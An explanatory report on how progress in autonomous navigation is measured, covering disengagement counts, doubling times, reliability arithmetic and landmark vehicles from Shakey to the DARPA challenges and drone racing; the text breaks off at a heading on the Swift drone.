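# Rates of progress in autonomous navigation and mobile robotics

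## What progress in navigation means and how its rate is measured

Autonomous navigation is a machine's ability to get from one place to another without colliding with anything or having a person steer it. Mobile robotics is the branch of engineering that builds these machines, such as driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and planetary rovers. To measure how fast they have improved, we need to define the task and decide what to count.

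A navigating machine must do several things at once. It must work out where it is (localisation), usually by comparing sensor readings with a map or by using satellite signals. If it has no map, it must build one as it goes (mapping). It must also recognise what is around it, including things that move (sensing, or perception), choose a path (planning), and move its wheels, rotors or legs to follow that path (control).

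*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides in a Volkswagen van running Autoware, a free and open-source self-driving software package. The van covered 236 kilometres on a suburban route, and a human had to take over 30 times. Perception errors caused twelve of the takeovers. In eight of those, the software lost track of an object that was still there. Once the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate towards it. Planning caused eight more takeovers, mostly because the van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane. Localisation failed once, when the estimated position drifted about two metres on a highway and stayed wrong for the rest of the ride. The link between computer and vehicle dropped out three times, twice in the middle of a steering manoeuvre. In the remaining six cases, the safety driver, who sits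 in the car ready to take control, stepped in although the van was driving safely and legally. A machine can get much better at one of these jobs and still travel no further without a takeover, if another job is what stops it.

### Who is driving

What counts as a failure depends on the human's role. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, level 1 and level 2 features are driver assistance, which means the person is still driving, with help on steering, speed or both. At level 3, the person is not driving but must take over when prompted. At level 4, the system must reach a safe stop by itself if something goes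 wrong, though it may work only in certain places or weather. Level 5 removes that restriction.

To a bystander, supervised testing looks like driver assistance, because in both someone sits at the wheel while a computer steers. The two differ in how the system is designed, and *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), treats a test car as autonomous whether or not a safety driver is watching over it. In driverless operation, the driver's seat is empty, and a remote assistant may send the car information or a new goal but does not steer or brake. California requires companies to go through these phases in order, and the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for light vehicles as 50,000 miles of testing in each phase.

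The obvious event to count during supervised testing is the disengagement, when a car leaves automated mode because the system could not continue or the human took over. The count is unreliable, however. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that safety drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss dangerous moments that pass without harm by luck. Zhao and colleagues also expect people to pay less attention and trust the car more as it improves, in which case disengagements could fall faster than the danger does.

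The definition of a disengagement has been unstable. California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered takeovers that followed a detected failure or that safety required. When the state abolished the reports in 2026, the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and concluded that the reports had given no meaningful insight into safety. Companies probably interpreted the rule inconsistently too. They must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction.

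### Distance, speed and reliability

Most of the evidence on progress uses one of three measures, which include distance and speed. Distance can mean the longest single journey or the running total of a fleet. *Safety Impact*, the data page of the robotaxi company Waymo, reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) up to June 2026. A fleet's total depends on the number of cars as well as how well they drive. Speed is easier to interpret when the course stays the same, but it reaches physical limits sooner because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

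Reliability is the mean distance between failures, or total distance divided by the number of failures. For the van above, it is 236 kilometres divided by 30 failures, or 7.9 kilometres. Excluding the six needless interventions raises it to 9.8 kilometres, a 25% increase, though the van is the same. The figure therefore means little unless we know which failures were counted.

### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

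To compare a gain over five years with another over twenty, it helps to convert both into a doubling time. Suppose a quantity grows by the same percentage every year and multiplies by some ratio over t years. It has then doubled ln(ratio) / ln 2 times, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each doubling took

T = t ln 2 / ln(ratio).

If a hypothetical robot's mean distance between failures rises from 200 miles to 3,000 miles in five years, the ratio is 15, ln 15 is 2.71, and the doubling time is T = 5 × 0.693 / 2.71 = 1.28 years, or about 15 months. This is equivalent to growth of 72% a year. The formula uses only the two end points, so an error in either changes the result. If the robot had really started at 400 miles, the doubling time would be nearly 21 months. The formula also gives a doubling time for any two rising numbers, whether or not the growth was exponential.

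To check whether growth is exponential, people plot the data with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth then makes a straight line. A power law, in which multiplying the elapsed time (or the effort, or the amount of data) by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor, makes a curve that flattens as it rises, because each doubling takes longer than the last. It becomes straight only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too.

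On a logarithmic scale, an S-shaped curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why using the most common version, the logistic curve. Its equation is y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the quantity, y′ is its rate of change and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential at rate k. When y reaches half of L, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k.

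The table shows three invented histories of a robot's mean distance between failures, in miles. One doubles every two years, one grows as the square of the programme's age, and one follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3,000 miles.

| Year of programme | Exponential | Power law | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 225 | 204 |
| 8 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 900 | 1,221 |
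| 16 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 2,261 |
| 24 | 102,400 | 3,600 | 2,952 |

Someone with measurements from years 4, 6 and 8, each uncertain by 15%, could not tell which history the measurements came from. By year 24, the highest and lowest histories differ by a factor of about 35.

More early data may not help locate the ceiling of an S-curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling, so even unlimited exact measurements below that point give no information about where the ceiling is. They also find that when an S-curve is fitted to ordinary noisy data, its bend tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, wherever the real bend is.

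A dispute over language models shows the difficulty of choosing a curve to describe progress. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had earlier found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on software tasks. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data. The S-curve matched the raw values much more closely than METR's exponential (a mean squared error of 27 against 340), and its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed in June 2025.

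The comparison is lopsided, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. METR fitted the logarithms of the values, whereas the comparison uses errors in the raw values, which depend mostly on the few newest and largest ones. Sandberg and colleagues' work also suggests that a premature fit would produce a bend like this one, five months before the last data point. In Ge and colleagues' favour, the trend line was slightly less straight when METR (2026) re-estimated the newer models with an updated set of tasks, although the doubling time remained 196 days. Ge and colleagues claim only that the data alone cannot rule out a slowdown. Trends in navigation often rest on fewer than 15 data points.

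### The chance of finishing a trip

A passenger wants to know how likely the machine is to complete the trip. Estimating this from the mean distance between failures requires an assumption about how failures occur. The simplest is that every stretch of road carries the same risk, regardless of what happened on earlier stretches.

Let m be the mean distance between failures and d the length of the trip. Cut the trip into n short pieces. Each piece has length d/n and a chance of failure of about d/(nm), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − d/(nm)) multiplied by itself n times. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

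P = exp(−d/m).

Setting P to one half gives d = m ln 2, so half of all trips succeed when their length is about 0.69 times the mean distance between failures, m. Only 37% of trips of length m succeed.

A machine with a mean distance between failures of 1,000 miles finishes a 10-mile trip with probability exp(−0.01), or 99.0%, and a 1,000-mile trip with probability exp(−1), or 36.8%. Making the machine ten times as reliable raises the probability to 99.9% for the 10-mile trip, a change a passenger would hardly notice, and to 90% for the 1,000-mile trip. To finish the longer trip 99% of the time, the machine needs a mean distance between failures of about 100,000 miles. This is one reason a convincing short demonstration is weak evidence of reliability in long service.

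METR used the relation to compare self-driving with its other tasks. It multiplied the mean distance between disengagements, as recorded by users of Tesla's driver-assistance system, by ln 2 to get the half-success length. It found that this length doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than for software.

The formula also gives the amount of driving needed to establish a claim. P falls to 5% when d is about 3m, so if a fleet has driven d miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its mean distance between failures is at least about d/3. Zhao and colleagues cite a calculation of this kind by the RAND Corporation, in which a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers in the United States, who have 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

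The van's rides averaged 9.1 kilometres and its mean distance between failures was 7.9, so the formula predicts that 32% of the rides, about eight of the 26, would have no takeover. Six had none, which is well within what chance would produce with so few rides. But the risk was far from even along the route, as the formula assumes it to be. Takeovers clustered at low speeds, and six of them happened on the final segment, where parked vehicles blocked the lane. The same arithmetic shows how a component with a high success rate can still interrupt many rides. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a takeover, a success rate of 98.7%, but with about 12 lights per ride, that means a traffic-light takeover on roughly one ride in seven.

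### Why every rate depends on the conditions

Strictly, m applies to one version of a machine in one set of operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places in which it runs. Zhao and colleagues use the constant rate only for a finished design in an unchanging environment, and treat a major software update or a move to another city as the start of a new, unknown rate. They add that a falling trend does not mean every update was an improvement. If the latest update made things worse, extrapolating the trend would not reveal this until the next failure came early.

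Conditions alone can change a rate by a large factor. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets, and it estimates that the humans have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robot's record can likewise get worse when the robot moves somewhere harder, even if its ability hasn't changed.

A car's average distance between failures can fall even when the car becomes more reliable on every kind of road, if more of its driving shifts to hard roads. Consider a hypothetical car that averages 10,000 miles between failures on easy roads and 1,000 on hard ones, and does 90% of its driving on easy roads. Its overall average is about 5,300 miles. A year later, it is twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but its developers now do 90% of the driving on hard roads. The overall average drops to about 2,200 miles, less than half the earlier figure.

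The bias can also run the other way. METR warns that Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they know it works well, which would make its figures look better. Chris Urmson, co-founder of the self-driving company Aurora, made a related point about test fleets in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*. He noted that miles on an empty freeway are easy to accumulate, but that a company learns less from them than from miles in a busy city. A company can therefore raise its mean distance between disengagements by choosing easier roads.

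Records are a biased measure of progress because they count only the best run. Suppose a robot makes repeated runs, each lasting until it fails, and failures occur at a constant rate. The longest of ten runs will on average be 2.9 times the mean distance between failures, and the longest of a hundred will be 5.2 times. A team that makes a hundred runs instead of ten can therefore expect a record nearly 80% longer from the same robot. A record also never goes down, so a chart of records rises or stays level even if the machines get worse. A rate of progress read from such a chart is more reliable when the number of attempts behind each point is known, but for the early machines it seldom is.

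## Landmark demonstrations, 1966 to 1995

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the project. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes Shakey as the first robot able to reason about its surroundings and its own actions. It moved around rooms and corridors with doors, light switches, ramps and boxes to push.

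Shakey's software had three layers. The lowest ran the motors and read the sensors. The middle layer combined these operations into actions, such as going to a place or pushing an object, and interpreted the camera images. The top layer was a planner that worked backwards from a goal to find a sequence of actions, typically six, that would achieve it. The researchers invented the A* search method to find the shortest route. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

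Shakey's vision lagged far behind its planning. According to *Historical Perspective*, part of a National Academies Press report on the US Army's unmanned vehicles, each move covered a few metres and took about an hour. Most of that time went to image processing, even though the rooms contained only plain, straight-edged blocks. The researchers had considered perception less important and left it to assistants.

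### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart was a robot the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a mainframe computer. Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University, wanted it to cross a cluttered room using only what the camera showed.

Moravec's first program tracked features as the Cart rolled forward and used their shifts in the image to work out their positions and the Cart's motion. Moravec (1980) recalls in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* that it got the wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. A 20-metre course took about 27 moves, so even with a 10% error rate the chance of getting every move right was 0.9 to the power of 27, or 6%. Moravec then noticed that pet lizards swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, apparently to judge its distance, and built a mechanism to slide the camera sideways.

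The final program, which Moravec describes in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, repeated the following cycle:

1. The camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart.
2. In the middle picture, the program chose about 30 features, which were small patches that it should be able to find again. It measured how sharply the brightness of each patch varied in four directions and scored the patch by the lowest of the four values. A blank wall varies little in any direction, and a straight edge varies little along its length, so the best scores usually went to corners.
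3. The program searched for each feature in the other eight pictures, first in blurred, shrunken copies and then in sharper ones. Near objects shift more than far ones when the camera moves, so the distance to a feature is fb/s, where f is the camera's focal length, b is the separation between two camera positions and s is the feature's shift in the image. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gave an estimate. The program added these up as 36 bell curves, with narrower curves for pairs taken further apart. Correct matches piled up in one peak while wrong ones scattered, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough.
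4. To work out how far the Cart had moved, the program looked for the previous stop's features in the new middle picture. The distance between two stationary objects stays the same wherever the camera is, so the program discarded features whose distances to the others seemed to have changed. It usually kept 10 to 20, and calculated the shift and rotation that best fitted their old positions to the new ones.
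5. The program then planned a path. It drew each obstacle as a circle on the floor, enlarged the circle by the Cart's radius, and treated the Cart as a point. The shortest path is the one a string would take if someone laid it between the circles and pulled it tight.
6. The Cart drove the first 0.75 metres of the path and stopped. Its motors were so imprecise that the program could predict the result only to within about 20%.

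Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. Moravec had one week for serious testing before the laboratory moved, and reported five runs. Three covered about 20 metres each. The two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, although in one the Cart ended up manoeuvring in front of a cluttered wall, and in the other its battery ran low just before the last gap. Moravec cut short two other indoor runs because the program failed to detect a cardboard tree, whose blank white surface had no features to track.

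The Cart did worse outdoors. It moved so slowly that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between stops. The program was using the shadows' edges as landmarks, so its estimate of the Cart's position drifted until it treated a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program, and the Cart then hit a cardboard obstacle.

The five runs covered a little over 60 metres in total and had four failures (two undetected trees, a restart and a collision), or about one every 15 metres. Carnegie Mellon University's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* gives a similar figure, reporting that the Cart became confused about every 20 metres.

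### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's next large project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), an eight-wheeled truck that carried its own computers and generators. The contractor, Martin Marietta, began with paved roads. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) sets out the requirements for the first public test, in May 1985. The truck had to cover one kilometre at 5 km/h, and it could follow a stored map for up to a quarter of the distance if its vision system lost the road. It averaged 3 km/h, according to National Academies Press.

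The ALV found the road by its colour. Pavement was bluer than the dirt beside it, so subtracting the blue image from the red one made the boundary stand out. The program predicted the road's position from the previous image, sampled pixels there, and used them to set a threshold between road and non-road. It then traced the road's edges and converted them into points on the ground. This took about two seconds per image. Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987) report in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* that, at top speed, the truck could travel up to 18 metres before the next image.

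In June 1986, the ALV drove 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 km/h, and in October it reached 20 km/h on a stretch without obstacles. Martin Marietta had planned for it to drive 20 kilometres at 20 km/h that year, with intersections and obstacles. The ALV reached the planned speed, but its longest run was less than a quarter of the planned distance.

The project then moved off-road. From August 1987, the ALV used a laser scanner to avoid bushes, rocks and steep slopes on routes of several kilometres, at 3.5 to 5 km/h. It completed about 75% of these runs, but it could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, and the researchers chose routes without smaller ones. During tests, people followed the truck on foot, ready to press a stop button. DARPA cancelled the funding in 1988.

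### VaMoRs and VaMP

In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015), Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, explains that the Autobahn was attractive for autonomous driving because it was visually simple. It has no pedestrians, crossroads or traffic lights, and its curves follow a fixed design rule.

The rule is that curvature changes steadily with distance along the road. If l is the distance ahead of the vehicle, the curvature there is

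C(l) = C₀ + C₁l,

where C₀ is the curvature at the vehicle and C₁ is how quickly it changes. On flat ground, these two numbers describe the shape of the road ahead. The program combined them with the vehicle's own position and motion, and kept updating the whole set of numbers.

From its latest estimate, the program predicted where the edges of the road would appear in the next image. It searched for them only in small windows of 32 by 32 pixels around the predicted places. If the edges were slightly off, it corrected the estimate:

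new estimate = prediction + K × (measured edge positions − predicted edge positions),

where K determines how much weight the new measurement gets. This is a form of Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering. The estimate summed up everything the program had learned from earlier images, so it did not need to store them.

The Cart's program searched for whatever features were in the room, while Dickmanns's program only checked a few numbers in its existing road model. About a dozen ordinary microprocessors could therefore complete a cycle in 80 milliseconds, but the program worked only on roads that fitted the model.

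In 1987, VaMoRs, a five-tonne van, used this method to drive more than 20 kilometres on a section of Autobahn not yet open to traffic. It reached 96 km/h, the limit of its engine. At that speed, it covered 2.1 metres per cycle, less than three times the Cart's 0.75 metres, but its cycle was roughly 10,000 times shorter. VaMoRs did not detect obstacles, and according to National Academies Press, shadows, puddles or dirt on the road markings could lead to errors.

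Its successor, VaMP, was a Mercedes saloon that could also track other vehicles. On motorways near Paris in 1994, it drove in traffic at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes, although the safety driver had to approve each change by switching on the indicator. During one lane change, a bus ahead pulled into the same lane. VaMP slowed to follow the bus, then requested another lane change and overtook it.

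In 1995, VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It controlled its own steering and speed for more than 1,600 kilometres, about 95% of the distance it attempted. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on the Munich group's website, it usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h and reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch. It drove five stretches of more than 100 kilometres without human help, the longest about 160. The safety driver started each of the more than 400 lane changes, because VaMP did not monitor the road behind it on this trip. At top speed, the driver also looked out for distant obstacles. The driver took over at construction sites, where yellow lines replace the white ones, because the two looked the same in VaMP's black-and-white images.

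### Navlab

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh named its series of test vehicles Navlab. The first was a converted Chevrolet van. Dean Pomerleau, a researcher there, trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer it. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN could learn to steer from a human driver's example in under five minutes. By 1991, ALVINN had driven at more than 80 km/h.

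Pomerleau later replaced ALVINN with a program named RALPH. *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) divides steering into three steps: sample the image, determine the road's curvature, and measure how far the vehicle is from the centre of the lane. Besides lane markings, the program could use ruts, discoloured patches of road and the position of the car ahead.

In July 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan. The hardware and software cost under $20,000, according to Jochem's account in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015). RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists new road surfaces without markings, low sun and shadows among the reasons the researchers had to take the wheel.

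Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5* reports that human drivers also worked the accelerator and brake throughout the American trip. They had to judge the speed and the gap to the car ahead, so the minivan's 98.2% is not comparable with VaMP's 95%.

### The growth in speed and distance

| Machine | Task | Speed | Longest stretch without help | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, around 1970 | Rooms with plain blocks | A few metres an hour | No published figure | Setting goals, keeping the rooms simple |
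| Stanford Cart, 1979 | Cluttered rooms | 3–5 metres an hour | About 20 m | Setting the destination, stopping failed runs |
| ALV, 1986 | Paved test road | 10 km/h, or 20 km/h on a clear stretch | 4.5 km | Emergency stop |
| ALV, 1987–88 | Open country | 3.5–5 km/h | Several km | Choosing routes without small obstacles, emergency stop |
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Empty Autobahn | Up to 96 km/h | More than 20 km | Watching for obstacles |
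| VaMP, 1995 | Autobahn with traffic | Usually 80–130 km/h, at most 180 km/h | About 160 km | Starting lane changes, construction sites, distant obstacles |
| Navlab 5, 1995 | American highways | Set by the driver | No published figure | Accelerator, brake and 1.8% of the steering |

The Cart and VaMP are the best pair for measuring growth, because both controlled their own steering and speed. If we take 4 metres an hour for the Cart and, for VaMP, 105 km/h, the middle of its usual range, speed rose by a factor of about 26,000 in 16 years. The doubling time is 16 × 0.693 / ln(26,250) = 1.09 years, or 13 months. Other speeds from the table give 12 to 14 months. The longest stretch without help rose from 20 metres to 160 kilometres, a factor of 8,000, doubling every 15 months.

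The growth was far from steady, however. Nearly all of the gain in speed came by 1987, when VaMoRs was 24,000 times as fast as the Cart. VaMP's usual speed eight years later was only about 10% higher, since engines and speed limits allow little increase above 100 km/h. Distance grew at least a thousandfold by 1987, and VaMoRs might have gone further on a longer empty road. Over the next eight years, distance grew at most eightfold, taking at least 32 months to double. The doubling times for the whole period therefore do not describe progress well either before or after 1987.

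Faster computers explain some of the early jump. National Academies Press estimates that computing power rose about 200-fold, from about half a million instructions per second on the Cart to about 100 million by the end of the ALV programme. Road-following speed rose about 10,000-fold over the same period. Better methods and easier tasks may each account for part of the difference.

### How much came from an easier task

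The Cart had to find its way between chairs and cardboard trees, whereas VaMP followed painted lines. Two ways of estimating the effect of this change in task give very different answers.

In 1971, another Stanford student, Rod Schmidt, programmed the Cart to follow a white line for about 15 metres at a slow walking pace. If that pace was 2 km/h, the Cart moved 500 times as fast as it did eight years later when avoiding obstacles, even though Schmidt had an older computer. Moravec found a similar gap with a program that kept the Cart straight by tracking points on the horizon. Each move took at most 15 seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes for avoiding obstacles. From Schmidt's Cart to VaMP, line-following speed grew only about 50-fold in 24 years, doubling about every four years.

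The other estimate tracks progress on the Cart's own task, avoiding obstacles. By 1996, vehicles in a later DARPA programme, Demo II, were using stereo cameras to avoid obstacles on grassland at up to about 10 km/h. This is 2,500 times the Cart's speed, a doubling time of about 18 months. Only a factor of about ten is then left to attribute to the change from avoiding obstacles to following marked roads. But the Demo II task was also easier than the Cart's in some respects, because the ground was fairly flat and the obstacles were spread out and at least half a metre high.

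The easier task therefore accounts for a factor of between 10 and 500 out of 26,000. The estimates differ because obstacle avoidance started much further behind line-following and improved faster. That improvement came late. In 1987, while VaMoRs was driving at 96 km/h, an experimental vehicle at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed two and a half hours of computing to cross six metres of open ground with stereo cameras, a speed of 2.4 metres an hour, which was slower than the Cart.

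### What a demonstration can establish

One successful run proves that something is possible, which can change what engineers decide to build. In the mid-1980s, as part of a large European research project called PROMETHEUS, Daimler-Benz planned to guide cars with cables buried under the road. Dickmanns proposed using cameras instead, and credits VaMoRs's 1987 runs and DARPA's work with persuading the other participants.

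A successful run shows that a machine can work, but is much weaker evidence of how often it does. If VaMoRs completed 20 kilometres without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its mean distance between failures was at least about 7 kilometres on an empty road in similar conditions. Organisers also choose the conditions of a demonstration. According to National Academies Press, the cross-country speeds of the ALV and Demo II vehicles came from controlled scenarios and do not indicate how the vehicles would perform on unknown ground.

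The ALV's off-road tests are more informative because the researchers reported the share of runs that failed. If 75% of runs of length d succeed and the risk of failure is constant along the route, the mean distance between failures is d / ln(1/0.75), or about 3.5 times d. For a 3-kilometre route, this is about 10 kilometres.

VaMP's 160 kilometres also can't be compared directly with the Cart's 20 metres, because it was the longest stretch between failures and the Cart's figure was a typical one. If VaMP's failures had happened at a constant rate, a longest stretch of 160 kilometres in a 1,600-kilometre drive would suggest about 43 stretches, averaging 37 kilometres. Using this average instead of the longest stretch lengthens the doubling time for distance from 15 months to 18. The true average was probably lower still, because construction sites broke the drive into many short stretches.

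For Navlab 5, even this rough estimate is impossible, because the 98.2% figure is consistent with very different distances between takeovers. People steered for 52 miles of the trip. RALPH averaged about 54 miles between takeovers if each lasted a mile, but only about five if each lasted a tenth of a mile.

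## Races run more than once: desert courses, drones and humanoid runners

A race provides some evidence about machines' abilities that a demonstration doesn't, because the organisers choose the course, every machine starts under the same rules, and the results include the machines that failed. If the organisers repeat the race with the same task, comparing the results shows how much the machines have improved in the time between, but in practice organisers usually change something between races.

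### The DARPA challenges

DARPA announced its Grand Challenge in 2003, after Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Vehicles had to cross the Mojave Desert within ten hours, with nobody on board and no outside help. The first race, in March 2004, drew 107 registered teams, and 15 vehicles started the 142-mile course, according to *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006). Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went the farthest, covering 7.36 miles (*Robots in the Desert*) before it got stuck on a rock (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). VaMP had driven about 100 miles without help nine years earlier, but on a motorway and with a safety driver.

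For the second race, in October 2005, 195 teams registered and 23 vehicles started. Five finished the 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. All but one of the starters went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

The longest run therefore grew 18-fold in 19 months, doubling every four and a half months. This understates the improvement, because the vehicles that finished had no more course to drive. We can avoid this limit by using results from the whole field and assuming that all the vehicles in a race had the same constant risk of failure per mile. If five out of 23 survived 132 miles, the mean distance between failures in 2005 was 132 / ln(23/5), or about 87 miles. In 2004, the longest of 15 runs should have been about 3.3 times the mean, which puts the mean at 2.2 miles.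 The mean therefore grew 39-fold, doubling every three and a half months. The vehicles actually differed a great deal, so the estimate is rough, but it correctly predicts that only one or two vehicles in 2005 would fail within 7.36 miles.

DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million for the second race and moved the route. In both years, it kept the exact course secret until two hours before the start. Each team then received a list of GPS points, with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit at each one. The vehicles did not have to choose a route, and they did not have to deal with traffic, because officials paused the slower vehicle whenever a faster one caught up.

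We don't know how much the new route contributed to the better results, but Stanley's test record suggests that most of the gain was real. Thrun and colleagues counted a failure whenever the person on board had to intervene. The mean distance between failures rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, doubling roughly every seven weeks. Stanley then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, so we can be 95% confident that the mean had reached at least 139 miles. The chance of finishing a 132-mile course is exp(−132/20), or 0.14%, with a mean of 20 miles, and 39% with a mean of 139 miles.

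### What changed in Stanley's software

DARPA had told the competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the whole course. The Stanford team concluded that the difficulty was in the software, and two of its programs accounted for much of its success.

One of them built a map of obstacles from five laser scanners on the roof. It divided the ground ahead into a grid and at first marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But the lasers measured ground up to 30 metres away, where an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point by 26 centimetres. On test data, the program marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacles. Some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

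The team noticed that the error depended on the time between the two measurements. The tilt estimate drifted gradually, so two points measured in quick succession had nearly the same error, which cancelled out when the program compared their heights. Points measured further apart in time could differ in height simply because the estimate had drifted. The final program therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between the measurements. It marked an obstacle only if

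p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is the probability required.

A person drove the car over clear ground to set δ, α and the size of the drift. The software labelled everything under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as an obstacle, then adjusted the values until the map agreed with the labels as well as possible. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 22.0%. Both figures are low because most of the ground beside the track was flat.

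The other program let Stanley drive faster. The lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, far enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated that winning would require 35 mph. A camera could see further, but drivable ground changes colour with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of it would work for the whole course.

Stanley's software solved this by retraining itself during the drive. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, located it in the camera image, and summarised its colours as a small set of bell curves. It then searched the rest of the image for similar colours, often as far as 70 metres ahead. When the car moved from pavement to grass, the program adapted in less than a second. Because colour alone is unreliable, the camera did not influence steering. If the camera system found no clear path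 for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours 5 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm.

During the race, Stanley's laser data froze 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, which put phantom obstacles into the map. Stanley swerved sharply four times and once drove onto the bank beside the track, which happened to be drivable.

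### The Urban Challenge

In 2007, DARPA moved its race from the desert to a mock city. According to *Toward Robotic Cars*, by Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, 11 driverless vehicles shared the streets with about three dozen conventional ones. They had to cover 60 miles, obey California's traffic rules and choose their own routes. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior came second. Stanley's sensors had all faced forward, but Junior needed sensors facing in every direction because other vehicles could approach from anywhere.

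The 2005 and 2007 results do not give a rate of progress, because driving 132 miles alone in a desert and driving 60 miles among other vehicles are different tasks. Thrun thought the cars were still far too unreliable for practical use, and noted that no DARPA event had tested them on roadworks or newly altered roads.

### Drone racing from 2016 to AlphaPilot

In drone racing, small four-rotor aircraft fly through a series of square gates. Human pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Autonomous drones first raced in 2016, at a robotics conference in South Korea. Eleven teams took part, and the winning drone passed 10 of the 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). Its average speed was 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace.

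The 2019 AlphaPilot contest offered a $1 million prize. More than 400 teams registered, and *AlphaPilot* (2020) reports that nine qualified for a season of three races and a final. They all flew the same model of drone, supplied by the organisers. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues, 2021) reports that each team got only an hour with one drone the day before a race, enough for two to seven short flights. On race day, a team's software might run on a drone the team had never flown.

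The South Korean team KAIST won the first race by passing two gates. De Wagter's team, from Delft University of Technology, passed none, because the lighting was very different from that in the tests. In the second race, the Delft drone became the first to finish a course. It won the final in 12 seconds, at an average of 6.75 metres per second. Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, then flew the course in six seconds.

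The organisers had originally planned races of up to three laps of about 300 metres each, but the winning run in the final was a single lap of about 80 metres.

### How Swift beat human champions

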